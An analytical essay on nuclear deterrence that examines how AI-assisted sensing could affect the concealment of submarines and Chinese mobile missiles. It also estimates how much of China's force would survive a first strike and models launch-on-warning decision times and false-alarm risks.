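Combining many cheap sensors could help more than improving one. Suppose ten microphones cover the same stretch of water, each with a 30 per cent chance of detecting a passing submarine and a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm over the same period. If a program reports a submarine only when at least two microphones register one, it detects 85 per cent of submarines and has a 0.4 per cent chance of a false alarm. These figures assume that the microphones' errors are independent, but a passing trawler could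 set off several at once.

According to Breaking Defense (2024), navies already use algorithms to some extent to piece together acoustic clues from scores of scattered sensors over long-range networks. Civilian science adds more data, and *Fluid Foundations* warns that ocean sensing for purposes such as climate research could make the oceans more transparent than ever before, even though the instruments are not built to find submarines.

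AI can also direct each drone in a fleet to where it is most likely to help. The fleet's usefulness depends on the size of the search area. A thousand underwater drones moving at 12 km/h with a sweep width of 10 km would have a 94 per cent chance of detecting a submarine within a day in an area of one million square kilometres. Across 300 million square kilometres, their chance would be 1 per cent. If the submarine were quiet enough to cut the sweep width to 1 km, the chance in the smaller area would fall to 25 per cent.

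Drones are more threatening in coastal seas, where China seems to be strongest. Horowitz (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission, said that China's underwater drones could challenge the US Navy, especially in narrow waters such as the Taiwan Strait. He thought China could lead in fielding such systems because it has more industrial capacity and is readier to use imperfect ones. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a planned network in five layers from the seabed to space. In a 2025 submarine-hunting exercise, Chinese and Russian forces shared tracking data in real time, but this does not show that they can find a quiet submarine that is trying to escape.

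Few measured results are available, and they concern easier tasks than finding missile submarines. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Photo of the Week* (2026) reports that 20 small drone boats built at MIT can act as a single sonar array 100 times the size of one mounted on a ship. The boats map the seabed, which is stationary, whereas submarines move and try to avoid detection. Wylie (2026), in *Active & Passive Sonar Demonstrated for Autonomous Undersea Warfare*, reports that the company Ultra Maritime detected and located underwater drones during a US Navy exercise, but gives no detection ranges.

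Better software does little about three practical limits on underwater drones:

- Power. The power needed to push a vehicle through water rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so a drone that doubles its speed drains its battery about eight times as fast and travels a quarter as far. Fetter and Sankaran think that only a nuclear-powered drone could match a missile submarine's speed and endurance.
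- Communication. A submerged drone cannot send ordinary radio messages. It can use sound, which carries little data, takes more than a minute to travel 100 km and may warn the submarine. Or it can surface to report, and perhaps lose its target.
- Range. A small drone has little room for a large sonar array, which would help it hear faint sounds from far away and tell where they come from.

Some proposed systems are meant to get around these limits. The US military research agency DARPA has funded long-endurance underwater drones that might track submarines. The US Navy has tested a small quadcopter that floats on the surface to listen and then flies to catch up with its target. Fetter and Sankaran note that such systems have not yet been proven in real operations.

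### If AI speeds up the science

Most sceptics reason from sensors that exist or seem plausible today. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask what happens if AI speeds up research. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, so that by 2040 the field would have made progress that would otherwise take a century.

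The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class missile submarines and operate them for decades. In this scenario, before the last one deploys, sensing technology would already be 50 years ahead of what planners would have expected by the end of its service life. Pruet and colleagues write that no government has the structures or experience to prepare for "a century of military science occurring every decade".

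They present this as an illustration and don't predict when or whether it will happen, but they do point to relevant research. Engineers are using AI to separate magnetic signals from noise and to combine different types of signal. AI is also beginning to show promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though there was no confirmed breakthrough when the paper appeared. Such materials would make very sensitive magnetic sensors easier to use outside a laboratory.

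The argument is strongest against forecasts that assume a normal pace of invention, such as a claim that something is implausible for several decades. It is weaker against limits set by physics. Even a century of research would not change how quickly a magnetic field weakens with distance, and if the theoretical range is 10 km, searching the open ocean would still take thousands of aircraft. Research might instead find a different signal to look for, or make sensors so cheap that an attacker can afford millions, but the attacker would still have to build the sensors, place them and keep them working in salt water.

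Faster research would also help the submarines, but perhaps less quickly. A navy can update its sensors' software every few months, but a submarine's shape and machinery are largely fixed for 30 or 40 years. Submarines already in service would have to rely on new tactics and added equipment.

### How submarines can answer

Decoys are among the cheapest of these additions. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that a navy could release hundreds or thousands of magnetic decoys for every missile submarine. Some could imitate the submarine's magnetic field, and others could hide it with stronger, changing fields. If each of ten submarines had 100 convincing decoys, an attacker would have to follow 1,010 objects. Software might learn to distinguish simple decoys from submarines, and decoys that also sounded and moved like a submarine would cost more.

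A navy can also add noise to the water near a port or strait so that listening sensors detect less. The noise reveals that something may be leaving, but not necessarily which submarine or where it is going. Escorts can check whether an attack submarine is following and drive away drones. Better ocean models let a crew predict where sound will fade, which is the advantage Friedman expected. Longer-range missiles enlarge the area where a submarine can hide, as they did for the Soviet Union.

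Quieting submarines remains the most lasting defense against detection, though each further reduction in noise may be harder to achieve. Making a submarine much quieter than the sea around it gains little unless the enemy's software can find signals well below the sea's noise. Quieting also does nothing against active sonar, whose echo depends on the hull's size, shape and coating.

The US government has been confident in its own missile submarines. A review of American nuclear policy, quoted in *See-through seas*, found no known credible near-term threats to them. States with fewer submarines or worse geography have more reason to worry, and that can cause trouble before anyone can reliably find a submarine. The Strategist counts a technology as a game-changer if it greatly reduces a state's confidence that its submarines can stay hidden, and a rumour or an exaggerated test could do that.

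A government that loses confidence that its missile submarines can stay hidden may send them to sea early in a crisis, surround them with escorts, or attack any drones that come too close. The Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018) warns that uncrewed vessels would make encounters around China's missile submarines harder to manage, because opposing forces need to communicate to avoid incidents. It considers a formal treaty between the United States and China unrealistic, since both countries keep submarine operations extremely secret and distrust each other. As a first step, it recommends that the United States clearly state its policy on China's sea-based nuclear weapons.

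## How much of China's force would survive a first strike

A leader considering a first strike would care more about how many warheads the other side could fire back than about whether any one silo, truck or submarine survived. The best published estimates of that number are for China. Its arsenal was so small for decades that a disarming attack looked conceivable, and several analysts have modelled one.

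### From garrison to launch site

Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, used a simplified exchange model to test whether China could have retaliated after a Soviet attack in 1984 and after American attacks in 2000 and 2010. Retaliation was far from assured in all three cases. China had deployed the road-mobile DF-31 by 2010, so mobility alone did not assure retaliation.

The result depends heavily on what happens to a launcher between its garrison and its launch site. *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu 2013) describes the usual routine, pieced together from Chinese media reports. In peacetime, crews keep the missiles in underground facilities. When war seems likely, they drive them to concealed sites, and when a launch order arrives, on to a launch site. In another version, the crews and missiles stay underground during the attack and come out afterwards to fire.

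Each stage gives the attacker another opportunity to find the launcher. If the chances of finding it at three stages are $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, and the stages are independent, the chance of finding it at least once is

$$d = 1-(1-q_1)(1-q_2)(1-q_3).$$

If the chance at each stage is an illustrative 30 per cent, $d$ is 66 per cent. Glaser and Fetter (2016), in *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, describe what is in effect a fourth stage. China stores most warheads away from the missiles, so in a crisis it would have to move them to the missiles on special trains and trucks, which American intelligence might recognize. Adding this stage, also at 30 per cent, would raise $d$ to 76 per cent. An attacker could also destroy the tunnels and bridges that the shipments have to use.

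### How much doubt is enough

Wu's 2013 article explains why China lived with this weakness for decades. He uses "first strike uncertainty" for the probability that an attacker will suffer retaliation. Under assured retaliation, by contrast, a state keeps enough weapons to strike back even after a surprise attack on forces at their normal level of alert. In theory, a state can achieve this with a very large arsenal, a very quiet submarine always at sea, silo missiles ready to launch on warning, or mobile missiles that keep moving at random. China had none of these and relied on its enemies' doubt that they could destroy all its nuclear weapons.

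Wu thinks Lieber and Press wrongly assumed that American intelligence was perfect. He also disagrees with the political scientist Avery Goldstein, who held that uncertainty about whether a first strike would destroy all of China's weapons was enough to deter an attack. The Soviet Union made nuclear threats against China in 1969, after China had tested its first bomb, so a little doubt was evidently not enough. Wu dates the change in Soviet and American opinion of China's ability to retaliate to the mid-1970s, when China deployed the DF-3, an intermediate-range missile. China's own leaders took longer to feel confident because they also wanted missile units that could launch independently, an ability that outsiders could not easily judge.

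This difference in knowledge can make a crisis more stable. If each side overestimates the other's ability to retaliate and knows the weaknesses of its own forces, both have reason to hold back. The difference also explains why China has been secretive. In 2013 Wu observed that American and Soviet silos were easy to see on Google Earth but Chinese ones were not. Outside analysts have since found China's new silo fields in commercial satellite images.

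A larger mobile force is much harder to destroy completely. If failures are independent, an attacker with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 25 launchers has about a 7 per cent chance of destroying them all. Against 132 launchers, it would need a 98 per cent chance against each for the same overall chance.

Not everyone agrees that China was content with doubt about whether its weapons would survive. *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel 2015) treats assured retaliation as China's existing strategy, and warns that American capabilities could create strong pressure to expand the force or adopt launch on warning. The two views are partly compatible, since a government can aim for assured retaliation for years without achieving it. Wu's model measures what China had achieved and is weaker evidence of what its leaders wanted. The recent expansion suggests that they now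 want more certainty.

In *Merits of Uncertainty*, a talk on the same model, Wu (2019) attributed the low survivability to a belief in the taboo against nuclear use and to preferring political control to survival. He thought it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical capacity.

### Survivors in 2025 and 2035

CSIS updated Wu's calculations for China's present force and for a possible force in 2035. It expects no silo missile to survive an American attack today. In 2035, two or three would survive even if China had filled its new silo fields with armed missiles. (The note to the chart gives a less demanding assumption, that half of the missiles carry warheads in peacetime.)

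The CSIS figure of two or three survivors among about 350 silos means that the attack destroys more than 99 per cent of them. That is plausible, but a rough check against two other estimates puts the number of survivors near the low end. Glaser and Fetter estimated that the United States had a 55 to 95 per cent chance of destroying all of about 20 older Chinese silos with 40 Minuteman missiles, or two per silo. That implies a success rate of 97 to 99.7 per cent against each silo, which would leave between one and ten of 350. In the older simulated attack on Russia, 24 of 360 silos survived two warheads each, a rate that would leave about 23 of 350.

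For mobile launchers, CSIS took the chances of detection from Wu's study. It assumed that China would disperse the launchers to underground forward sites and that every existing or planned brigade would have all its launchers by 2035. If the attack came in peacetime, very few launchers would survive. If Chinese forces were on high alert, at most 22 would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads. That result depends on continued improvement in American surveillance and on cautious assumptions about how reliable Chinese warheads are.

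CSIS expects the rest of the force to contribute little. China keeps one of its six missile submarines on patrol, but the submarines are noisy, and American forces would probably confine them to protected waters in a crisis. Their new JL-3 missile cannot reach most of the United States from those waters. Li and Wu (2024), in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China*, put its range at 9,700 km, barely enough to hit the north-west of the US mainland from near Qingdao.

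A longer-range missile might be easier to build than a quieter submarine. Glaser and Fetter calculate that a missile fired from the Yellow Sea needs a range of 10,000 to 12,000 km to reach cities on the US west or east coast. One submarine that survived there could add 12 warheads, a substantial gain for a country left with fewer than 30.

### Why the attack would still be a bad bet

Thirty 425-kiloton warheads could devastate American cities, but CSIS points out that advocates of better American missile defences hope to stop attacks of about that size. Li and Wu count 44 to 64 interceptors in the present system. If the United States fired two at each warhead, and each interceptor had the 30 per cent chance of success that Glaser and Fetter assume, between 15 and 19 of the 30 warheads would get through.

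The real number could easily be higher. Glaser and Fetter expect China to use decoys that the defence cannot distinguish from warheads in space, and to attack the radars that guide the interceptors. China could also explode a warhead in space to blind radars and heat sensors. Li and Wu argue that the defence might work better than this, because some decoys resemble a warhead only from the front and a radar in South Korea would see Chinese warheads from behind. China could disguise both ends of its decoys, but at extra cost.

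The attack would also use too much of the American arsenal. CSIS assumes that the United States would have to hold half of its deployed warheads in reserve against Russia. It has about 1,670 deployed strategic warheads, so about 835 would be available. Aiming two at each of China's 343 silos would take 686, leaving about 150 for the mobile launchers, naval bases, warhead stores and command posts. China could load missiles into only some of the silos and still force the attacker to aim at all of them, unless the attacker knew which were empty.

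Conventional missiles could fill part of the gap, but a war with China might already have used up many of them, and they lack the range to reach the silo fields deep inland. Aircraft waiting overhead for a launcher to appear would need control of the air. CSIS concludes that trying to exploit China's weakness would be dangerous, even though little of its nuclear force would survive.

### What counts as limiting the damage

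Glaser and Fetter asked whether the United States should try to keep the ability to destroy most of China's force. Their question, like Schelling's threshold, applies to a leader who already fears an attack. Such a leader might think a first strike worthwhile if it would reduce the number of cities lost from 100 to ten, although in peacetime the prospect of losing even one would almost certainly deter the leader from attacking.

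Glaser and Fetter used two standards for the damage the United States would suffer. The lower is ten medium-sized warheads on ten cities, and the higher is 40 equivalent megatons, enough to kill about 20 per cent of Americans. (Equivalent megatons account for one large bomb destroying less than several small ones of the same total yield.) In 2016 they judged that the United States could destroy China's silos and so keep the damage below the higher standard, but probably not below the lower one.

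China then had about 45 missiles that could reach American cities, roughly 25 of them mobile. Glaser and Fetter thought that the mobile missiles would probably survive, that 20 would launch successfully, and that about ten warheads would reach their targets even without decoys. They expected that once China had about 100 mobile missiles, which the US Air Force projected for around 2030, the United States would nearly lose its ability to meet the higher standard too.

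China already has 132 long-range mobile launchers. If all of them survived, 80 per cent worked and each missile carried a 300-kiloton warhead, they could deliver about 47 equivalent megatons before any interception, which exceeds the higher standard. The CSIS estimate of fewer than 30 warheads amounts to less than 17 equivalent megatons, which is far below the higher standard but could still destroy more than ten cities.

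The two studies disagree mainly about how many mobile launchers would survive. Glaser and Fetter state four conditions for their optimism about China's missiles:

- China puts its forces on alert early in the crisis.
- The crews can fire from unprepared sites.
- They hide competently.
- Launch orders can still reach them after an attack on China's command system.

Their second condition contradicts Wu's 2013 account, in which Chinese missiles could be fired only from sites surveyed in advance. An attacker that found every such site could make the surviving launchers useless. Glaser and Fetter think satellite navigation has very probably removed this restriction, although set-up would take longer. Their argument is technically persuasive, but crews seem to train mostly at prepared sites, and a first attempt elsewhere during a nuclear war might go badly.

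The fourth condition affects the whole force at once. If the leadership has a 50 per cent chance of getting a launch order through, an average of 20 retaliatory warheads may mean that either 40 warheads are launched or none are, unless local commanders already have authority to fire.

Glaser and Fetter concluded that the United States should give up trying to limit the damage from a Chinese attack. They thought that China could win the competition over mobile missiles, and that American and allied conventional forces could deter a large attack even if the United States could not limit damage. In their view, keeping that ability would add little protection for allies and increase the danger that one side would use nuclear weapons early for fear of losing the chance. They also assumed in 2016 that the conventional balance in East Asia favoured the United States and its allies, and their advice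 is more convincing if it still does.

### China's alert practice

How many Chinese missiles would survive depends on whether they are armed and dispersed when the attack begins, and the evidence on this is mixed. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, China keeps its forces on low alert, with warheads and missiles stored separately. Kristensen and Korda similarly estimate that nearly all Chinese warheads are in storage. On that estimate, many launchers that survived a surprise attack would have no nuclear weapons to fire until warheads reached them.

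But some units now train to respond faster. War on the Rocks quotes an assessment that Chinese missile brigades carry out "combat readiness duty" and "high alert duty", which apparently includes keeping one battalion ready to launch. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* finds the same trend in Chinese writing. A 2015 government paper prioritized early warning and rapid response, and a 2020 military text called for keeping land-based missiles on high alert.

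CSIS counts three Chinese early-warning satellites in orbit, and the encyclopedia article *Nuclear weapons of China* also lists four large radars. As recently as 2020, the Carnegie Endowment's *Modernizing Without Destabilizing* described a policy under which China might wait days or weeks before retaliating. Waiting gives leaders time to confirm what happened, but they can still retaliate only if enough missiles survive the first attack and any that follow.

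China publishes no official figures for its nuclear forces. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) warns that uncertainty about the growing arsenal has led to worst-case assumptions. Secrecy may therefore discourage an attack, but it may also encourage the United States to build more of the weapons that threaten China's force.

### Which input matters most

Glaser and Fetter cite RAND estimates of how many Chinese warheads would survive an American first strike. In these estimates, the number depends heavily on alert levels.

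| Alert level | 2003 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 15–27 |
| High | 15 | 41–72 |

Raising the alert level in 2003 would have increased the number of surviving weapons from six to 15. By the low 2017 estimate, new weapons had produced the same increase. High alert in 2017 would have multiplied the number of surviving weapons by about 2.7.

Li and Wu argue that halving or doubling either country's arsenal would have little effect on the American ability to limit damage, which depends more on intelligence. They are probably right about hidden missiles. Arsenal size matters more for silos, because an attacker that has to hold warheads back for Russia can aim several at only a limited number of silos.

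A simple calculation can test both claims. Let $N$ be the number of mobile launchers, $a$ the share that have dispersed, $k$ the chance of destroying a launcher the attacker has found, and $r$ the share of missiles that work. If the attacker knows every garrison, the expected number of working missiles left is

$$R = Nr\,[a(1-dk)+(1-a)(1-k)].$$

The table uses 132 launchers, each with one warhead already mounted, with $k$ set at 0.9 and $r$ at 0.8. The detection chances are illustrative and do not come from Wu.

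| Chance of finding a launcher at each of three stages | Chance of finding it at least once | Working warheads if 10% have dispersed | If 50% have dispersed | If 90% have dispersed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 17 | 45 | 73 |
| 30% | 66% | 14 | 27 | 40 |
| 50% | 88% | 12 | 17 | 21 |
| 70% | 97% | 11 | 12 | 13 |

If AI raised the chance of detection at each stage from 30 to 50 per cent, China's retaliation would fall from 40 warheads to 21 when nearly all the launchers had dispersed, but only from 14 to 12 when most were still in their garrisons. Better detection therefore reduces retaliation most when the force is already on alert, and has little effect in a surprise attack because the attacker already knows where the garrisons are.

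Other inputs have less effect. With half the launchers dispersed and a 30 per cent chance of detection at each stage, raising $k$ from 0.9 to 0.95 lowers the number of survivors from 27 to 22. Making the missiles 90 per cent reliable raises the number to 30.

*The Case For Campaign Analysis* (2021), which replicated and extended Wu's model, recommends calculating results across a range of values for each uncertain input. In this example, when 90 per cent of the launchers have dispersed, the number of survivors falls from 73 to 21 as the chance of detection rises from 10 to 50 per cent. Without knowing how well American sensors work, an analyst cannot justify a much narrower estimate.

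The stages may not be independent either. Some crews may hide badly at every stage, while others escape every time. If the attacker found the same half of the launchers at every stage, 53 warheads would survive instead of 21. Software that combined weak clues from several stages could reduce the number of survivors by identifying launchers that no single sighting would reveal.

### Dispersing earlier or firing sooner

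With a 30 per cent chance of detection at each stage, 26 more Chinese warheads would survive a first strike if 90 per cent of the launchers were dispersed instead of 10 per cent. An American leader who expected war might therefore want to attack before the launchers dispersed. China could remove that temptation by dispersing them early, but it might then seem to be preparing an attack.

Very good detection leaves the attacker little reason to strike before the launchers disperse. At 70 per cent per stage, only two more warheads survive if the attacker waits until nearly all the launchers have dispersed. But retaliation is also much weaker, which makes a first strike more tempting overall. Since China gains almost nothing from dispersing, it would have to find better hiding places, build more launchers or stop depending on hiding.

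Launch on warning is the main way China could stop depending on hiding its missiles. Suppose China has 100 armed silo missiles, each with one warhead, and an even chance of firing them before the attack lands. If the missiles are 80 per cent reliable, the silos would add 40 warheads on average. The mobile force provides the same number when 90 per cent of it is dispersed and the chance of detection at each stage is 30 per cent. In any one attack, however, the silos would contribute either about 80 warheads or almost none.

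American progress in finding launchers would not reduce that gain, because the United States already knows where the silos are. Launch on warning could therefore become more attractive to China as AI improves the search for its mobile missiles. CSIS thinks the silos will add little to China's ability to retaliate unless China adopts a mature launch-on-warning practice and builds a stronger warning system. China would have to detect the attack, decide and launch within 30 minutes, or about 15 if the missiles came from a submarine.

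## Warning, decision time and false alarms

The time available for launch on warning is the time between the launch of an enemy missile and the last moment when an order can still launch the defender's missiles before they are hit. For land-based missiles fired between Russia and the United States, this is a little under 30 minutes. For missiles from a nearby submarine, it may run out before anyone has confirmed the attack. AI could help officers check a warning faster, but they might also check it less carefully because they trust the software.

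### Where the minutes go

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes the American warning procedure as a series of three conferences. When one sensor reports a possible missile, officers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, hold a Missile Display Conference and look for an innocent explanation. If a second kind of sensor reports the same thing, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If they become highly confident in the warning, they call a Missile Attack Conference with the president, who decides whether to fire.

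Satellites can detect a missile's hot exhaust at launch. Radar picks up the missile much later. The first American early-warning radars gave about 15 minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive, so a land-based missile would already be about halfway to its target when they detected it. Satellites made launch on warning more practical in the early 1970s.

NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, estimates that launching also takes time: two minutes for American land-based missiles and 12 for submarine missiles. A RAND report from 1975, in a collection from the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitudes about seven minutes after the president's decision. If enemy warheads land at minute 30, the last useful order for land-based missiles comes between minutes 23 and 28. If radar confirms the attack at minute 15,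 that leaves 8 to 13 minutes for assessing the warning, briefing the president and deciding.

The president would have only part of the warning time to make a decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* puts that part at less than ten minutes, and an NTI timeline puts it at two or three minutes at best.

Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* lists the minutes left for a decision once sensors have supplied enough evidence. The figures come from *Accidental Nuclear War* by Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) and are best guesses, with pessimistic and optimistic values in brackets.

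| Reported attack | Two kinds of sensor must agree | One kind is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles aimed at the United States | 15 (8 to 22.5) | 20 (15 to 25.5) |
| Land-based missiles aimed at Russia | 11 (2 to 20) | 16 (9 to 23) |
| Submarine missiles aimed at the United States | 0 (0 to 2.5) | 3 (0 to 5.5) |
| Submarine missiles aimed at Russia | 0 (0 to 1) | 0 (0 to 1) |

A government that acts on a warning from one kind of sensor, instead of waiting for a second kind to confirm it, gains about five minutes against land-based missiles but accepts more false alarms. Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries require two kinds of sensor in calm periods and only one in a crisis. Even with only one required, a government has almost no time to decide if the missiles come from submarines. A 1968 history of the US Strategic Air Command nonetheless suggested that firing on warning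 was "the best military answer" to a submarine attack on American silos.

### Waiting for the explosions

The Soviet Union considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), Soviet radars could not detect missiles early enough, and satellites would not have added much time. The Soviet Union planned instead to absorb an attack and retaliate with its surviving forces.

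In peacetime, the Soviet launch system physically could not carry out a launch order. After an alarm, the leaders could issue a "preliminary command", which switched on the channels for sending a launch order. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders could still decide not to respond, for example if only one warhead had exploded. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union began preparing to retaliate while an attack was still under way, but it would have waited for the first explosions before launching.

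Soviet planners could accept this delay even though they expected to lose most of their launchers. One document estimated that only about 15 per cent of the mobile launchers would survive, but that these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. The number of weapons that survive may therefore matter more than the share that survives. A country with 20 mobile launchers and the same survival rate would be left with three.

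Russian doctrine has explicitly mentioned launch on warning since 2020. Podvig thinks the basic Soviet procedure probably remains in place and that Russia may have published the option partly to make an attacker less certain.

A simple threshold shows why a force that is easy to find pushes leaders towards launch on warning. Let $q$ be the chance that a warning is real, $M$ the harm done by launching at a false alarm, and $V$ what the state loses by waiting if the attack is real. Launching looks better than waiting when

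$$q > \frac{M}{M+V}.$$

Suppose the harm from a mistaken launch, $M$, is 100, and $V$ is the added harm from waiting if the attack is real. If most of the force would survive an attack, $V$ might be 5, and leaders should be more than 95 per cent sure that an attack is under way before they fire. The threshold falls to 67 per cent if waiting would be half as harmful as a mistaken launch, and to 50 per cent if the two would be equally harmful. When an adversary gets better at tracking launchers and submarines, $V$ rises and the threshold falls, even if the warning system is unchanged.

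It is hard to choose a value for $V$, because retaliation cannot stop warheads already in flight. The threat to retaliate is useful mainly before an attack, when it may prevent one. A government therefore has a reason to announce that it will launch on warning, but also a reason to wait when the alarm comes.

Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) wrote *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* at the request of Congress for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government. They found that more survivable forces would reduce the pressure on a president to decide quickly, but considered American forces highly survivable already. They were most worried about decision time in an attack on the national leadership. They recommended protecting command systems and training senior advisers, but opposed giving up the option of a prompt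 launch because they thought it helped deter attacks.

### How much a warning proves

Suppose that, before any alarm, the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000. A sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one peaceful day in 1,000. When it reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real is

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.99}{0.0001 \times 0.99 + 0.9999 \times 0.001} \approx 0.09.$$

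The sensor looks very reliable, but about 10 out of 11 of its alarms are false because real attacks are so rare. If a second, independent sensor with the same accuracy also gives an alarm, the chance that the attack is real rises from 9 to 99 per cent.

The calculation depends on the sensors making mistakes independently. The table shows what happens if some causes of false alarms affect both sensors at once. The last column starts from a 1 in 100 chance of attack, as leaders might assume in a severe crisis.

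| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that always trigger the second | Chance the attack is real after two warnings, starting from 1 in 10,000 | Starting from 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 49% | 99% |
| 50% | 16% | 95% |
| All | 9% | 91% |

If only a tenth of the false alarms have a shared cause, the chance that two warnings in ordinary times indicate a real attack is no better than even. If all of them do, the second warning adds no information.

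AI could create a shared cause of false alarms in separate sensors. A satellite and a radar measure different things, so a flash of sunlight that causes a false reading in one should not affect the other. But if the same program interprets both, or if two programs were trained on the same simulated attacks, both signals may be misread in the same way. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that developers would have to rely on simulated data because there is no large set of data from real nuclear attacks. An enemy or a third party could also try to fool the software.

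A crisis makes false alarms more dangerous because leaders already think an attack is more likely before any warning arrives. One warning is then enough to make them 91 per cent sure that an attack is under way. That exceeds the threshold of 67 per cent for a state that would lose a lot by waiting, but not the threshold of 95 per cent for a state with a survivable force. If fear has led the leaders to overestimate the risk, and the true chance before the warning is still 1 in 10,000, the chance that the attack is real is only 9 per cent.

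American practice during the Cold War had a similar weakness. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about the enemy's intentions. Any two of these were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, intelligence might already point to an attack, so a single false alarm from satellites or radar could produce such a warning. Because NORAD took the threat of sabotage seriously, it also treated an unexplained sensor failure during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack.

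If a satellite reports a launch and a working radar then detects no missiles, the chance of a real attack falls from 9 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. But officers have to wait until any missiles would have come within the radar's view, and a submarine attack may leave no time for that.

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) models this trade-off for an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to warn a leader now or wait. In each period, the analyst updates the probabilities of the possible stages of a crisis, projects how soon an attack could come, and compares the harm from a false alert with the harm from a warning that arrives too late for the planned response. The model accounts for dependence between signals, so the analyst does not count the same evidence twice.

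The model was tested on the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor, where the Japanese fleet's radio silence was informative but American analysts misinterpreted it. The model is better suited to a crisis that builds up over days than to a missile alarm that lasts minutes. In either case, someone has to estimate the costs and probabilities in advance, even if software then applies them instantly.

In the best-known false alarm, on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported several missiles coming from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, looked for visual confirmation, judged the alarm to be false and reported that. Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. This is less certain because under Soviet procedure the General Staff would normally have waited for explosions even after a preliminary command. Reporting an attack at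 such a tense time would still have been dangerous.

### Models of accidental war

An inadvertent nuclear war begins when a state wrongly concludes that it is under attack and fires in what it believes is retaliation. Wallace and colleagues modelled this danger using NORAD's records of false alarms and concluded that, if the superpowers adopted launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. Leaders might still refuse to fire after such an alarm, so the chance of war could be lower.

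Barrett and colleagues added the chance of a crisis and the chance that leaders would respond. They trace each kind of false alarm through the American conferences and assume that Russia has a similar procedure. Between 1977 and 1983, the United States recorded 43 to 255 alarms a year that led to a Missile Display Conference. Each year, either none or two of these went on to a Threat Assessment Conference. No American alarm is known to have reached a Missile Attack Conference.

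In the model, a serious crisis between the United States and Russia occurs about once in 50 years and lasts 13 to 30 days. During a crisis, a routine alarm becomes serious if officers cannot explain it in the time available. The table gives the resulting annual probability of inadvertent war.

| Assumption | Average | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might believe a false alarm at any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
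| Leaders would believe one only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

These estimates depend heavily on how leaders would react, and there is almost no evidence about that. For calm periods, Barrett and colleagues used a single case from 1995, when Russia briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible submarine missile and did not retaliate. From that case, their formula gives an average chance of one in three that leaders would launch at the next such alarm. They had no cases from a crisis, so they treated every launch probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Both assumptions may well be too pessimistic, but the model leaves out many other ways a warning system could fail.

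The absence of a nuclear war so far rules out few estimates of the annual risk. If the risk of an inadvertent war were 2 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one from 1975 to 2026 would be about 36 per cent. At 7 per cent, the chance would be less than 3 per cent, so the top of the range looks too high.

The model is more useful for comparing ways to reduce the risk. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. If both secretly lowered their alert level half the time, the risk would fall to about 0.5 per cent. False alarms are only part of the danger. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, describes 14 scenarios, many of which begin with an intentional attack or a conventional war.

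### Faster checking

AI could reduce the risk by helping officers explain alarms sooner. Barrett and colleagues assume that the time needed to explain an alarm varies at random around an average of $y$ minutes. If leaders have $w$ minutes, the chance that an alarm is still unexplained when time runs out is

$$e^{-w/y}.$$

Their most likely value for $y$ is 3.5 minutes. The following table applies the formula to a 30-day crisis in which an average of 12 routine alarms, about the middle of the American record, arrive at random. It shows the chance that at least one alarm lasts longer than the decision time, assuming that one kind of sensor is enough.

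| Apparent attack | Decision time (minutes) | Average check takes 3.5 minutes | 1.75 minutes | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles aimed at the United States | 20.25 | 4% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Land-based missiles aimed at Russia | 16 | 12% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| Submarine missiles aimed at the United States | 3.25 | 99% | 85% | 2% |
| Submarine missiles aimed at Russia | 0 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

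Checking alarms twice as fast almost removes the danger when the apparent attack comes from land-based missiles. It helps much less when the attack seems to come from a submarine, unless checks become faster still. Faster checking cannot help when leaders have no time to decide. This formula depends only on the ratio of $w$ to $y$, so an attack that halves the decision time cancels the benefit of checking twice as fast.

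The table probably overstates how much AI helps, because it applies the same speedup to every check. Software may quickly rule out a flock of birds or a known satellite but struggle with the rare alarm that closely resembles an attack. It also cannot make a radar detect a missile before the missile comes into view.

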